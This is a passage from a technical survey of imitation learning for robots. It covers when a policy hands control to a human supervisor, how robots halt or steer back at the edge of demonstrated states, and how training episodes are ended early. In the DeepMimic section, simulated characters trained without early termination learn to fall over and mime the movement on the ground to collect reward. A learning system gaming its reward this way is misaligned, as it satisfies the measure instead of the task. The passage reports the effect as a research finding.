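The study does not show how much of the advantage comes from the risk score. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger used thresholds from earlier recommendations or hand tuning, which were not adjusted to produce the same rate of handovers. The robots could also wait in a queue without anything going wrong, so the results concern interruptions and divided attention, and provide little evidence about a car that needs a driver within a second.

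### A score that ignores the supervisor's actions

Methods that compare the policy's action with the supervisor's assume that the supervisor acts consistently. But a person may steer left around an obstacle on one lap and right on the next, so a policy that steers right isn't wrong just because the person steers left. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* against LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, an older method that combines ensemble disagreement with the difference from the supervisor's action. EnsembleDAgger also needs the supervisor's action at every step, even while the policy drives. Their own method, RND-DAgger, uses only the state to decide when to hand over control.

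Random network distillation works with two networks. The target network has random weights and never learns anything. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the states in the training data. The drift score is the remaining error:

m(s) = ‖target(s) − predictor(s)‖²

The target's outputs are arbitrary but fixed, so the predictor can learn them where it has examples. Elsewhere it has to extrapolate, and its error is usually larger. Users have to choose the size of the networks instead of the kernel width that SHIV requires. In a simulated running task, smaller networks reduced the policy's reward from 2,490 to 2,167.

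The takeover threshold is a multiple of the average score on the training data. Biré and colleagues tried multiples from 1 to 4, and a multiple of 2 worked best in all three of their tasks. With that multiple, if the average score on the training data is 0.03, the supervisor takes over when the score exceeds 0.06.

RND-DAgger prevents rapid switching between the policy and the supervisor by using a waiting time instead of a second threshold. The supervisor keeps control until the score has stayed at or below the threshold for W consecutive steps. In a racing game with ten decisions per second, W was 30, or three seconds. In the running task, W was 5, and removing the wait raised the number of handovers from 708 to 1,985 with little effect on the reward.

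The score can also use several recent states. For example, driving towards a wall for several steps is a problem, though being close to one may not be. The racing version therefore used the previous ten states, but a longer history made the results worse in the running task.

With programs as supervisors and eight runs per method, RND-DAgger reached the goal of a maze in 72% of rollouts, compared with 63% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for LazyDAgger. In the racing game, all three methods completed about 94% to 95% of laps, but RND-DAgger needed 368 handovers, EnsembleDAgger 2,785 and LazyDAgger 3,437. In the running task, LazyDAgger had fewer handovers than RND-DAgger, at 312, but a somewhat lower reward.

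Much of the reduction in handovers in the racing game comes from the waiting time rather than the drift score. When Biré and colleagues added the same wait to LazyDAgger, its handovers fell from 3,437 to 759. EnsembleDAgger's fell to 77, but mainly because the supervisor hardly ever gave up control.

In a test on the racing game with a human supervisor, RND-DAgger performed about as well as HG-DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations. It took less of the person's time because the game could run faster than real time until a handover began.

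These figures exclude the time spent choosing the settings. Biré and colleagues searched over thresholds, waiting times, network sizes and history lengths, and kept the combination with the best final performance. A person supervising those runs, unlike a program, would have to spend time on each one.

RND-DAgger also lacks a risk score. It assumes that the policy needs help only in unfamiliar states, so it would probably leave the policy in control when the ring is slightly off-centre above the cylinder. Biré and colleagues acknowledge that an immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous in a fast-moving real setting. They have not tested the method on camera images, where random changes in the scene could keep the novelty score high.

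### A quota on handovers does not limit failures

ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot hands control to a person, regardless of how often it is about to fail. For example, if two policies each visit 1,000 states and the risk score ranks those states perfectly, a risk quota of 1% flags the ten riskiest states for each policy. If the weaker policy is heading for failure in 50 states, the quota misses 40 of them. If the stronger policy is heading for failure in only one, the quota flags that state and nine others in which the policy needed no help.

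Hoque and colleagues would ideally limit the supervisor's total burden, but they consider this hard to optimise directly, so they set a quota on handovers. If switching takes far more time than the corrections themselves, the quota also limits the burden. Performance is sensitive to the thresholds, and tuning them by hand takes time, whereas a supervisor can more easily say how often an interruption is acceptable. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the quota could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available, and higher in training than in later use.

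These are good reasons during training. A missed failure may waste only one rollout, and even a needless handover produces labels. But the assumption about switching costs matters, since in the ring task a person steered 42% of the time with a budget of 1%. Hoque and colleagues also leave the effect of different budgets to future work, so their results do not show how many more failures a smaller budget would cause.

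For a given policy and score, the designer can fix either the handover rate or the share of failures that the system misses, and that choice determines the other. For a robot at work, limiting failures is usually more important. But if an acceptable failure rate requires three times as many handovers, one person can look after fewer robots. The perfect records with human help don't show that the failure rate is acceptable, because 20 successes in 20 rollouts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Thresholds with a statistical guarantee are one response to this problem.

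The threshold can also be adjusted using the person's judgments. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) trains a network to distinguish the supervisor's behaviour from the policy's. The robot halts when its behaviour has looked unlike the supervisor's for β steps in a row, and a person then judges whether it would have failed. If not, β rises by 1, making the system more tolerant. If the person has to stop the robot because the system missed a failure, β falls by 3. β levels off when there are about three false alarms for every missed failure, so the designer sets the ratio between the two errors rather than the person's workload.

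This rule still needs someone to notice missed failures, at least while β is adjusting. It can also be slow. In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, Ablett and colleagues estimated that β had to be at least 30, 35 and 50 steps for the predictions to be right more often than not. At ten steps a second, that is a delay of 3 to 5 seconds in rollouts that last 7 or 8 seconds. The predictions were better than chance in most cases, but they did not consistently improve with more data, and ensemble uncertainty was sometimes more accurate. Calling for help when either score raised an alarm gave the most dependable results overall.

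## Halting or steering back at the support boundary

A robot that works alone has nobody to hand control to when it nears the edge of the states its supervisor visited, so it must carry on, stop, or try to steer back. Lee and colleagues compared these three responses. Their method, Derivative-Free Recovery (DFR), steers the robot back towards the demonstrated states and stops it if that fails. It needs no supervisor during the rollout and no model of how the robot and the objects around it move.

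DFR uses the demonstrations as evidence of what is safe, which helps when safety rules are hard to write down. A surgeon may find it hard to say how much tension tissue can bear, especially in terms a robot could check from an endoscope image. But heavily stretched tissue will be rare or absent in the surgeon's demonstrations, so a robot that stays close to them will mostly avoid it.

### One boundary for each time step

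Like SHIV, DFR draws its boundary with a one-class support vector machine. Such a classifier can discard a small share of the recorded states as outliers, so a single boundary for the whole task may leave out a stage that occurs only at the start.

Suppose 120 demonstrations of 100 steps each all start with the gripper in a raised position that it never returns to. Only 120 of the 12,000 recorded states, or 1%, are then starting states. An estimator that may leave out 5% of the data can drop up to 600 states, including every starting state. A robot that halts outside the resulting boundary would halt before its first movement.

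Lee and colleagues use a separate estimator for each time step. The first is trained on only the 120 starting states and can leave out at most 6 of them, so the raised position stays inside the boundary.

The drawbacks are that each estimator learns from 120 examples instead of 12,000, and that the robot has to keep pace with the demonstrations. If the supervisor took 30 to 60 steps to reach an object, then at step 45 the gripper is still approaching in some demonstrations and already lifting in others. With so few examples of each, the estimator may classify a robot that is merely slow as outside the support. DFR avoids one version of this problem by pausing its step counter during a recovery, so a long recovery doesn't put the robot behind schedule.

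### How close to the boundary the policy may act

Let gₜ(x) be the decision function for time step t, which is positive inside the boundary and zero on it, and let u be the action that the learned policy proposes. The policy keeps control as long as

gₜ(x) > λ‖u‖

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the action, and λ is a setting that reflects how much the score could fall per unit of action. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the policy's next action, so small movements are acceptable close to the boundary but large ones only well inside it.

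Suppose that the score changes by at most 0.2 for each centimetre the gripper moves, and that a command to move 1 centimetre moves it by at most 1.5 centimetres. The command can then lower the score by up to 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so λ should be 0.3 per centimetre commanded. At a score of 0.5, the policy may command a 1-centimetre move, because the score will still be at least 0.2 afterwards. At a score of 0.2 it may not, because the score could fall to −0.1, but it may command a half-centimetre move, which lowers the score by at most 0.15.

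If λ is too low, at 0.1, the policy could make the 1-centimetre movement from a score of 0.2 and end up at −0.1, outside the boundary. If λ is 0.8 and the score peaks at 0.6 in the middle of the demonstrations, the policy could never move a full centimetre. Lee and colleagues leave λ as a setting to tune because, without a model, the designer doesn't know exactly how far an action will move the system.

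### Steering back by trial and error

The simplest response, once the rule no longer lets the policy act, is to send zero action for the rest of the rollout. This is the early-halting method in Lee and colleagues' comparison. DFR tries to raise the score instead. With a model of its own movements, a robot could calculate the best direction. Without one, it has to move to find out, and every attempt changes its state, so it can't compare several directions from the same spot. DFR works as follows:

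1. Make a small random test movement, much smaller than g/λ.
2. Compare the score before and after. If the score did not rise, reverse the direction.
3. Take a larger step in the chosen direction, still smaller than g/λ.
4. Get a new action from the policy and apply the rule again. If the action is still too large, go back to step 1.

In the example with λ = 0.3, the score is 0.20 and the policy wants to move 1 centimetre. The robot can make a small test movement and then a larger step, which together may cover up to 0.20/0.3, or about 0.67 centimetres. It tests a movement of 0.05 centimetres, and the score falls to 0.19. It then moves 0.5 centimetres in the opposite direction, which raises the score to 0.29 if the gripper moves exactly as commanded. The policy can resume only when the score is above 0.30, so the robot tries again. This time the test movement happens to be in the right direction,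 and the next step raises the score to 0.40, so the policy resumes.

If no direction helps, the score may sink towards zero. The permitted movements shrink with it, so the robot gradually comes to a standstill.

However, DFR doesn't change the learned policy, so if the policy outputs the same movement towards the boundary after each recovery, the robot may go back and forth until the rollout ends. DFR is likely to work better when an outside disturbance has pushed the robot off course than when the policy itself is steering it the wrong way.

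### Why the robot stays inside, and a gap in the proof

Lee and colleagues prove that the robot never enters a forbidden state under these conditions:

- The robot starts inside the estimated support, and the estimated support contains no forbidden state.
- The score changes by at most L per unit of distance between two states.
- An action of size ‖u‖ changes the state by at most K‖u‖.

Given the limits on the score and on movement, an action can change the score by at most LK‖u‖, so the designer sets λ = LK. The rule lets the policy act only when the score is above LK‖u‖, so the score is still above zero afterwards. If the recovery acts, the test and the step have a combined size of at most g/(LK), so they can lower the score by at most g, which leaves it at zero in the worst case. A robot that starts inside the boundary therefore stays inside, where there are no forbidden states.

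The proof has a gap because it doesn't cover the switch from one time step's estimator to the next. If the demonstrations move steadily to the right, a gripper that lags behind might score 0.02 at step 7 and −0.05 at step 8 without moving. An extra margin would close the gap. If the score of a fixed state changes by at most c between consecutive estimators, the policy should act only while g > λ‖u‖ + c. A single estimator for the whole task would also close the gap but would bring back the problem of the missing starting states.

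### The pushing task and the surgical robot

In the simulated test, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal without touching two forbidden regions that it had no information about. The supervisor was a program trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues removed lasting momentum from the simulation, so that objects came to rest after each step. They also left the joint angles out of the support estimate, because the estimator needed much more data when it included irrelevant measurements.

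Lee and colleagues sorted rollouts into completed, collided and halted, counting a rollout as halted if it ran out of time without a collision. Averaged over different amounts of training data, DFR had 83% fewer collisions than the policy without recovery, but its completion rate was only 65% of that policy's. With more demonstrations, the two completion rates became comparable. Early halting also kept collisions low, even with very few demonstrations, but it completed fewer rollouts than DFR. Lee and colleagues plot its completion rate but don't state the number. DFR was the slowest, at 1.50 seconds per rollout, compared with 0.13 seconds without recovery and 0.07 seconds with early halting.

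Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what happens after a halt. If the policy without recovery completes 60 of 100 rollouts, collides in 30 and runs out of time in 10, the reported averages imply that DFR would complete 39, collide in about 5 and halt in 56. If someone can reset the task and every new attempt has the same odds, retrying until the robot either completes the task or collides ends in completion about 88% of the time with DFR, compared with 67% without it. If a halted robot blocks a production line until the next morning, the 56 halts may be worse than the roughly 25 collisions that DFR prevents.

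The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a red line on gauze. A moving platform shook the gauze during the test but not during the demonstrations. Straying more than 4 millimetres from the line counted as a collision, and following it for 40 millimetres counted as completion. Lee and colleagues report that DFR raised completions from 24% to 52% and lowered collisions from 76% to 12%, with the remaining 36% of DFR rollouts halting. They report no result for early halting on this robot, so it is unclear how much of the drop in collisions came from stopping and how much from steering back.

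DFR lowered completions in the pushing task but more than doubled them on the surgical robot, probably because it supplied corrections that the policy had not learned. Lee and colleagues recorded the robot's demonstrations from a controller that followed the line without feedback and never strayed from it, so the demonstrations contained no examples of returning to the line.

The surgical test also violates the condition on movement, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The platform can carry the line away from the instrument even when the robot does nothing. A collision rate of 12% is a large improvement, but it shows how far results can fall short of the guarantee when the surroundings move on their own.

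### Halting something that is still moving

The condition on movement requires that a zero action changes nothing. This suits an arm that moves to a commanded position and waits, but a car at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres in a fifth of a second with no throttle or steering, so no value of K satisfies the condition there.

A zero action only lets a car coast, so halting it requires braking. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs nearly 4 seconds and 56 metres to stop. If it leaves the support on a bend, it may leave the road long before then. If it stops in its lane, the vehicle behind may hit it. Halting can also make a walking robot fall. Its weight can be ahead of its standing foot mid-stride, and if its joints freeze at that moment, it will topple. If its motors switch off, it will collapse.

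A system with momentum therefore needs a threshold that depends on speed. At 20 metres from the boundary, the same car can stop in time from 10 metres per second, which takes about 6 metres, but not from 30 metres per second. The designer also has to decide what "halt" means. For a walking robot, it might mean taking one more step and then standing still, which the robot can also fail to do.

After a fall, a humanoid also needs a skill for getting up. In *StableMimic* (2026), half of the training resets place the robot in or near poses from recorded get-up motions, such as lying face down or on its back. The paper claims recovery only from the range of poses sampled in training.

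For continuous movement, the mathematician Nagumo gave a condition in 1942 for staying inside a region. Whenever the system is on the boundary, its velocity must point inwards or along the edge. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, build a recovery controller for robot arms on this condition. Their score h is positive where the camera can see the goal and the policy's vision network can recognise it. The controller changes the policy's action as little as it can while ensuring that

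rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive setting. The score may fall quickly far from the boundary, but on the boundary it may not fall at all. (The inequality in the paper has a sign that would forbid inward movement at the boundary, presumably a misprint.) This rule restricts only movement towards the boundary, whereas DFR's rule also blocks a large action that would take the robot back to the middle. DFR can't tell the two apart in advance, because it doesn't know which way the score rises.

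On a real arm in an uncluttered scene, the controller raised one policy's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. Ahmed and colleagues call their method an "execution guarantee", but the remaining failures show that it doesn't guarantee task success. The method assumes that the controller can set the arm's velocity directly. This is roughly true of a slow arm, but a fast car at the boundary can't reverse its velocity at once, so its region would have to exclude states from which it can no longer turn or stop in time.

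### Learning the way back from other demonstrations

DFR uses random test movements to return to the support of the demonstrations, although the demonstrations may already show how to get there. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) presents RECO, a method that uses the demonstrations to guide this return.

The main example is a simulated taxi on a 5 by 5 grid that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. A state combines the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination, which gives 500 states. The taxi may reach a square that no demonstration covers for the current passenger and destination, but that it drove through in a demonstration with a different passenger. RECO collects all the recorded moves between squares, regardless of passenger or destination, and calculates the shortest route to a state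 that the supervisor demonstrated for the current trip. The policy then resumes from there.

The trigger in this version is simply whether a state appears in the demonstrations. If the recorded moves offer no route back to the demonstrated states, the taxi requests an action from the supervisor. After 150 demonstrations, a taxi without RECO still called the supervisor in 60% of test episodes. The best version of RECO needed almost no calls after about 80 demonstrations and performed nearly as well as the supervisor.

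The method works only if the ignored details don't affect the moves. A designer can ignore the passenger when working out how the taxi gets from square to square, but can't ignore the taxi's north-south position while keeping its east-west position, because a wall may block an east-west move in one row and not in another. Ponnambalam and colleagues rely on someone who knows the task to choose which details to ignore. The best version starts with several such choices and uses the one that keeps the most detail while still offering a route back.

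They also tested a continuous version in which each action gives the agent a push that fades over the following steps, so the agent doesn't come to rest between decisions. Here recovery starts when the agent is too far from the nearest demonstrated state. The recovery policy is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the demonstrations, and if it finds no way back, the agent continues with the ordinary policy. With enough demonstrations, RECO earned more reward than the ordinary policy, though both earned less than the supervisor. The test favoured recovery because the demonstrations always started on the same half of the map as the goal. When they could start anywhere, RECO had no noticeable advantage.

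This is some evidence that recovery can work in a system with momentum. But it offers no guarantee like DFR's, and the agent was simulated, so hitting a wall would not have harmed anyone.

### Moving the object back

DFR's test movements are little help when the robot is in a familiar position but the object isn't, because moving an empty gripper slightly doesn't move a bottle on the far side of the table. Gao and colleagues, whose policies mostly failed when an object started outside the demonstrated area, developed a recovery method that brings the object back.

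The method represents an object by a set of points fixed to it and estimates how often each point appears in each place in the demonstrations. If the average density at the current position falls below a hand-tuned threshold, the recovery policy takes over and plans a short path for the object towards higher density. A second network, trained on the same demonstrations, converts that path into robot actions. It can do this in places the demonstrations never covered because movements are expressed relative to the object, so pushing a block 5 centimetres to the left is represented the same way anywhere on the table. Once the density is high enough, the original policy resumes.

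| Task | Original policy, object outside the demonstrated area | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 10% | 93% |
| Putting a square part on a peg (simulated) | 0% | 80% |
| Putting a bottle on a plate (real arm) | 0% | 70% |

On the bottle task, recovery from outside the demonstrated area succeeded more often than the original policy did inside it, where its success rate was 60%. Gao and colleagues suggest that recovery moves the bottle to where demonstrations are most concentrated, whereas it may start anywhere in the demonstrated area in an ordinary trial. The method needs a model of each object and an estimate of its position and orientation, so it can't yet handle towels or cables.

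In these tests, the object was out of place from the start, so they don't show whether the density score would react in time if the policy itself knocked the bottle away halfway through the task. Two benchmarks from September 2026 come closer to this. *RoboRecover* (2026) replays recorded actions until something has gone wrong, then gives the tested policy control. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts policies in altered scenes, for example with an object out of place, and gives them up to 520 steps to finish the original task. Neither measures detection delay, because the benchmark sets when recovery begins.

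### Returning to an earlier stage of the task

A failed grasp often leaves the robot and the object close to positions seen in the demonstrations, so recovery may depend more on returning to an earlier stage of the task than on correcting the robot's position. Rewind-IL, by Zheng and colleagues, returns the robot to such a stage and lets the policy try again.

Before the robot starts work, Rewind-IL uses a vision-language model to mark moments in the demonstration videos that would make good restarting points, such as just after a grasp closes. It stores the policy's internal summary of the camera images and robot readings at each of these checkpoints. During a rollout, it compares the current summary with the stored ones and records the arms' commanded position at the closest match. A checkpoint becomes available once the match has not improved for 30 steps (one second), which suggests that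 the robot has just passed it.

Rewind-IL monitors the TIDE score, which measures how sharply the policy has revised its own plan. When the score crosses its threshold, the arms move straight back to the recorded position. Rewind-IL then deletes the old plan so that it can't influence the new attempt, and the policy starts again.

Returning to a checkpoint restores the arms but not the objects. If someone has reopened a drawer that the robot closed, returning to a checkpoint recorded after it was closed would be useless. Rewind-IL therefore switches to an earlier checkpoint if the scene now resembles that one more closely. It doesn't check that the scene suits the checkpoint before moving, which Zheng and colleagues leave to future work. It also assumes that nothing blocks the direct path back.

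In six real tasks with 20 rollouts each, Zheng and colleagues varied the alarm and where the robot returned. In one comparison, they replaced TIDE with FAIL-Detect, an existing alarm that measures how unfamiliar the policy's inputs and outputs are. In another, they kept TIDE but moved the robot back only until the alarm cleared.

| Alarm | Where the robot returns | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
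|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not return | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| TIDE | Checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect | Checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| TIDE | Just far enough to clear the alarm | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Under disturbance, the weaker alarm lowered performance by 9 percentage points, while the poorer choice of where to return lowered it by 56, nearly all of the benefit. Zheng and colleagues explain that a robot that stops as soon as the alarm clears is still on the path that led to the failure, so the policy is likely to fail again.

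DFR also steers back only until its rule lets the policy act again. It moves towards the demonstrated states instead of retracing a failing path, so the result doesn't show that DFR would do as badly. But the result suggests that a score high enough for the policy to take its next step may be too low for it to finish the task. A separate, higher threshold for returning control might help. LazyDAgger has a separate return threshold, but Lee and colleagues did not test one for DFR.

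## Ending training episodes that leave the supervisor's states

When a simulated robot drifts off course, it can start again instead of having to find a way back as a physical robot must. Many training methods therefore end an episode (a rollout during training) once the policy strays too far from the supervisor's states. Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives a number called the reward after every step. During training, the policy tries different actions, and those that lead to a higher total reward become more likely.

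The demonstrations have a smaller role here than in behaviour cloning because they only limit which states the policy trains in. The policy learns what to do in those states from the reward.

### Removing the states a supervisor rarely visits

Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems*, propose an emergency stop for training. A person can press a button when the policy goes somewhere useless, or a program can work out from recordings where the supervisor goes. The recordings need to show only states, so a video without the supervisor's commands may be enough. For a task with a finite number of states, the automatic version works as follows:

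1. Record a number of rollouts by the supervisor.
2. For each state s, calculate h(s), the share of those rollouts that visit s at least once.
3. Remove states, starting with the lowest h(s), as long as the removed values add up to no more than an allowance ξ.
4. Train the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but end the episode, with no further reward, whenever the policy enters a removed state.

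Suppose a delivery company has recorded 1,000 drives through a town. The drivers never passed 400 of the junctions, passed six others on one drive each, and passed five more on two drives each. With ξ = 0.01, the 400 junctions use none of the allowance and the six use 0.006, which leaves 0.004, enough for two of the last five at 0.002 each. A policy trained in a simulation of this town no longer has to learn that those 408 junctions are of little use.

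### What the stops can cost

The supervisor sometimes visited some of the removed states, so stopping episodes there may rule out something useful. Ainsworth and colleagues bound this loss, assuming that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and that training can choose the supervisor's own policy. Let H be the horizon (T in earlier sections) and J the average total reward of a rollout.

If the supervisor itself acts under the stops, it loses reward only in rollouts that enter a removed state. The chance that a rollout enters at least one removed state is at most the sum of the chances of entering each one, and that sum is at most ξ if the estimates are exact. Each of those rollouts can lose at most H, so the supervisor's average reward per rollout falls by at most ξH.

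The best policy under the stops does at least as well there as the supervisor. Taking the stops away again can't lower that policy's total, because no reward is negative. Therefore

J(supervisor) − J(best policy under the stops) ≤ ξH

When ξ = 0.01 and H = 100, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible reward of 100, equal to the reward for one perfect step. If ξ is zero and the estimates are exact, there is no loss.

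The bound can be far too conservative when rare states come in a row. Suppose the supervisor takes a detour through 20 rare states in one of every 1,000 rollouts. Their values add up to 0.02, which exceeds the allowance, so the method removes only ten of them. Keeping the other ten has no benefit, because the policy can no longer complete the detour. Blocking the whole detour would affect only 0.1% of rollouts, with a loss of at most 0.1.

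The guarantee compares the policy with the supervisor rather than the best possible policy. If there is a shortcut that no driver ever took, the stops rule it out, and the bound does not count this as a loss. The bound applies to the best policy under the stops, which training may not find.

### Millions of demonstrations on paper, ten in practice

So far the visiting probabilities were exact. With S states and n demonstrations, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the loss is at most (ξ + ε)H with a probability of at least

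1 − S·exp(−2ε²n/S²)

For 100 states, an error ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the second term has to be 0.05 or less:

100·exp(−0.000002n) ≤ 0.05

This requires about 3.8 million demonstrations. Even then, with ξ = 0.01 and H = 100, the guarantee allows a loss of 11 out of 100.

The number is so large because the proof requires all 100 estimates to be accurate to within 0.001 at the same time. The argument for the ξH bound requires only the probability that a supervisor's rollout enters any removed state. A designer can check this directly by choosing the removed states first and then recording new demonstrations. If 29 new demonstrations all avoid the removed states, that probability is below 10% with 95% confidence, because a higher probability would produce 29 such demonstrations less than 5% of the time. The loss is then at most 10 out of 100, however many states the task has. The check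 requires more demonstrations if some of the new ones enter a removed state.

Ainsworth and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations in their main comparison, but they found in one test that ten were enough to choose a very good set of states.

### A frozen lake, a pendulum and a cheetah

Both results come from a simulated game in which a character has to cross a frozen lake with ten holes. The ice is slippery, so a command to go left moves the character left, up or down with equal probability. A character in a hole has a 1% chance of getting out at each step, so escaping would take about 100 steps on average if the episode didn't end first. Reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1, discounted by 1% for each step taken.

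Ainsworth and colleagues used the best possible policy as the supervisor and removed the half of the states that it was least likely to visit. Two standard learning algorithms then learned much faster than without the stops, and the final policy was only slightly worse. The paper reports gains of up to an order of magnitude. Removing more states sped up training further, until the removed states included some that the character needed to reach the goal.

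The supervisor did not have to perform well. Ainsworth and colleagues created weaker supervisors by adding noise to the best policy's decisions, and this hardly affected the policies trained under the resulting stops. A weak supervisor may still visit the right states, and the method doesn't copy its actions.

In continuous tasks, almost no state occurs twice, so counting visits doesn't work. The theory instead uses the share of time that the supervisor spends in the removed region. The bound becomes that share times H², which is quadratic like the εT² result. If the supervisor spends 1% of its time there and H is 100, the bound is 100, which is too large to guarantee anything.

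For the experiments, Ainsworth and colleagues used a simpler rule. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each measurement in the supervisor's rollouts and ended an episode when any measurement left its range. They tried this on two simulated tasks with 48 random seeds each:

- The policy had to balance a pendulum. Without the stops, it began by spinning the pendulum as fast as it could and learned to balance it only much later. With them, it soon learned to keep the speed down.
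- The policy had to make a two-dimensional cheetah run. Without the stops, many policies ended up scooting along with the cheetah flipped over. With them, training was faster and more reliable, and the final policies were better.

The supervisor in both tasks was the best policy from earlier training without stops. The results therefore show that a second round of training can be much faster than the first, but the total training time includes both rounds. A human demonstrator would make the first round unnecessary.

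Checking each variable against its own range can also miss unusual combinations of values. If a driver goes fast in the middle of the road and slowly near the kerb, a car speeding along the kerb would not trigger a stop, because its speed and position are each within range. A one-class support vector machine like SHIV's could exclude this combination, and Ainsworth and colleagues suggest trying one.

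The stops also don't end an episode in which the robot never leaves its starting position, since every demonstration begins there. Ainsworth and colleagues describe two remedies but test neither. One uses a separate set of states for each time step, as Lee and colleagues did, and needs more memory and possibly more data. The other counts visits to each state and ends the episode when the policy has visited a state more often than the supervisor did. Unlike a drift score for single states, this count could detect the car that keeps waiting at a green light.

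### A halt state inside a learned model

Some tasks have neither a simulator nor a robot to practise on, only a fixed set of recordings. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains networks on the recordings to predict what each action leads to, and lets the policy practise in this learned model. The policy may find states where the model is wrong and collect rewards there that don't exist in reality, for example from a leap a real robot can't make.

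The safeguard uses four networks with different starting weights. For a state s and an action a, it computes

disc(s, a) = the largest distance between any two of the four predictions

If the largest difference between the networks' predictions exceeds a threshold, the model moves the policy to an extra state called HALT. The policy can never leave HALT, and every step there gives a reward of −κ. Suppose four networks predict that a step will move the robot 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.30 metres. The largest difference is 0.30 metres, so with a threshold of 0.10 metres the step leads to HALT.

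Unlike the emergency stop, which depends on where the supervisor went, HALT depends on how well the model can predict. It therefore lets the policy enter states that appear in none of the recordings, provided the four networks' predictions for those states agree. As with any ensemble, the predictions may agree and still be wrong.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that the policy's total reward in this cautious model is roughly a lower limit on its reward in the real environment, apart from terms for the model's errors. In four simulated walking and running tasks, training without HALT worked fairly well at first, but performance could collapse after a few hundred updates. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, though it still depended heavily on the recordings. A four-legged walker scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from random actions.

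### Fallen characters in the training data

Simulated characters and humanoid robots can learn to imitate recorded human movement in a similar way. The recording gives a pose for every moment but not the forces that produce it, so the policy has to discover those by trial and error. *SimGenHOI* (2025) calls ending episodes early a standard technique in this field.

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) includes a much-cited test of the effect of ending episodes early. Its policies control a simulated human and receive a reward between 0 and 1 at every step for matching a recorded motion. Joint angles make up 65% of this reward, the positions of the hands and feet 15%, and joint speeds and the body's centre of mass 10% each. An episode lasts up to 20 seconds, or 600 decisions, but ends if a part such as the torso or head touches the ground, and the policy then receives zero reward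 for the remaining time.

Peng and colleagues trained policies for four movements with and without this rule. For the comparison itself they switched the rule off, so that every policy faced the same test. The scores are shares of the highest possible reward:

| Movement | Trained with early ending | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
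| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

They attribute the difference to the training data. An untrained character soon falls and can rarely return to the movement. If it falls one second into a 20-second episode of 600 decisions, 95% of the data show it struggling on the ground, and the network uses much of its capacity to model those states. If each episode ends at the fall instead, the same 600 decisions contain 20 attempts, each starting with the character on its feet.

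A second explanation is that ending the episode early with zero reward removes the incentive to fall over and mime the movement on the ground. Without early ending, some characters did this, which can earn a fairly high reward because a character on its back can still match many of the joint angles.

The comparison changes the data and the reward together, so it can't separate the two explanations. One way to separate them would be to end the episode at a fall but credit the policy with an estimate of the reward it would still have earned. Most of the figures also come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues report that other runs behaved the same way.

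Early ending barely improved walking, perhaps because a policy learns to stay upright early on and then produces little data from after a fall. The scores can also be misleading. In another test, Peng and colleagues kept early ending but started every episode at the beginning of the recording instead of at a random moment. The backflip policy still scored 0.730, though it only made a small hop backwards and never turned over in the air.

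### A threshold that loosens with skill

If an episode ends only when the character's torso touches the ground, the training data may include half a second in which it was already off balance. A stricter rule ends the episode as soon as the imitation becomes poor, but a policy nearly always imitates poorly early in training, so this rule would cut most early episodes short.

Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019), in *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, lower the threshold during training. Their reward also lies between 0 and 1, and an episode ends when the reward for a single step is below the threshold. The threshold falls linearly from 0.75 at the start of training to 0.5 at the end.

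The limit is strictest at the start of training. The early episodes are therefore very short, but each starts at a random point in the recorded movement, so together they cover all of it. The policy first learns what to do very close to the recording. As the limit loosens, it reaches positions farther from the recording and learns to deal with those as well.

Babadi and colleagues compared this decreasing limit with fixed limits of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and with no limit. They trained a wolf, an orc and a two-legged machine to walk at 1 metre per second, with five runs for each combination. The decreasing limit gave the best results for the orc and the machine. The fixed limit of 0.75 was unstable for both, because a small disturbance could end an episode. For the wolf, the fixed limit of 0.75 did about as well as the decreasing one. Babadi and colleagues point out that a four-legged animal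 rarely falls even with a poor policy, so the way training handles failures matters less.

This is reasonable evidence that the best threshold depends on the policy's skill. But the movements were simple, and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The recordings came from a search program, which is a convenient supervisor because it can produce a new walking cycle for any character within five minutes.

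### How far a humanoid may stray

Recent methods for humanoid robots usually measure the distance between the robot and the recording. *HDMI* (2025) uses videos of people to train robots to open doors and carry boxes. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a general model for whole-body movement. *Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy both to follow a recording and to get up after a fall.

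| Method | Distance limit | Orientation limit | Response in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HDMI* | 0.5 m for the root (the robot's base) and for other body parts | 1.2 radians (69°) | Ends the episode, with a 25-step minimum |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | 0.25 m for the pelvis, and 0.25 m in height for the pelvis, wrists and ankles | About 47° of tilt | Ends the episode at once |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.25 m in height for the root | 90° | Ends the episode with a probability of 0.5% per step |

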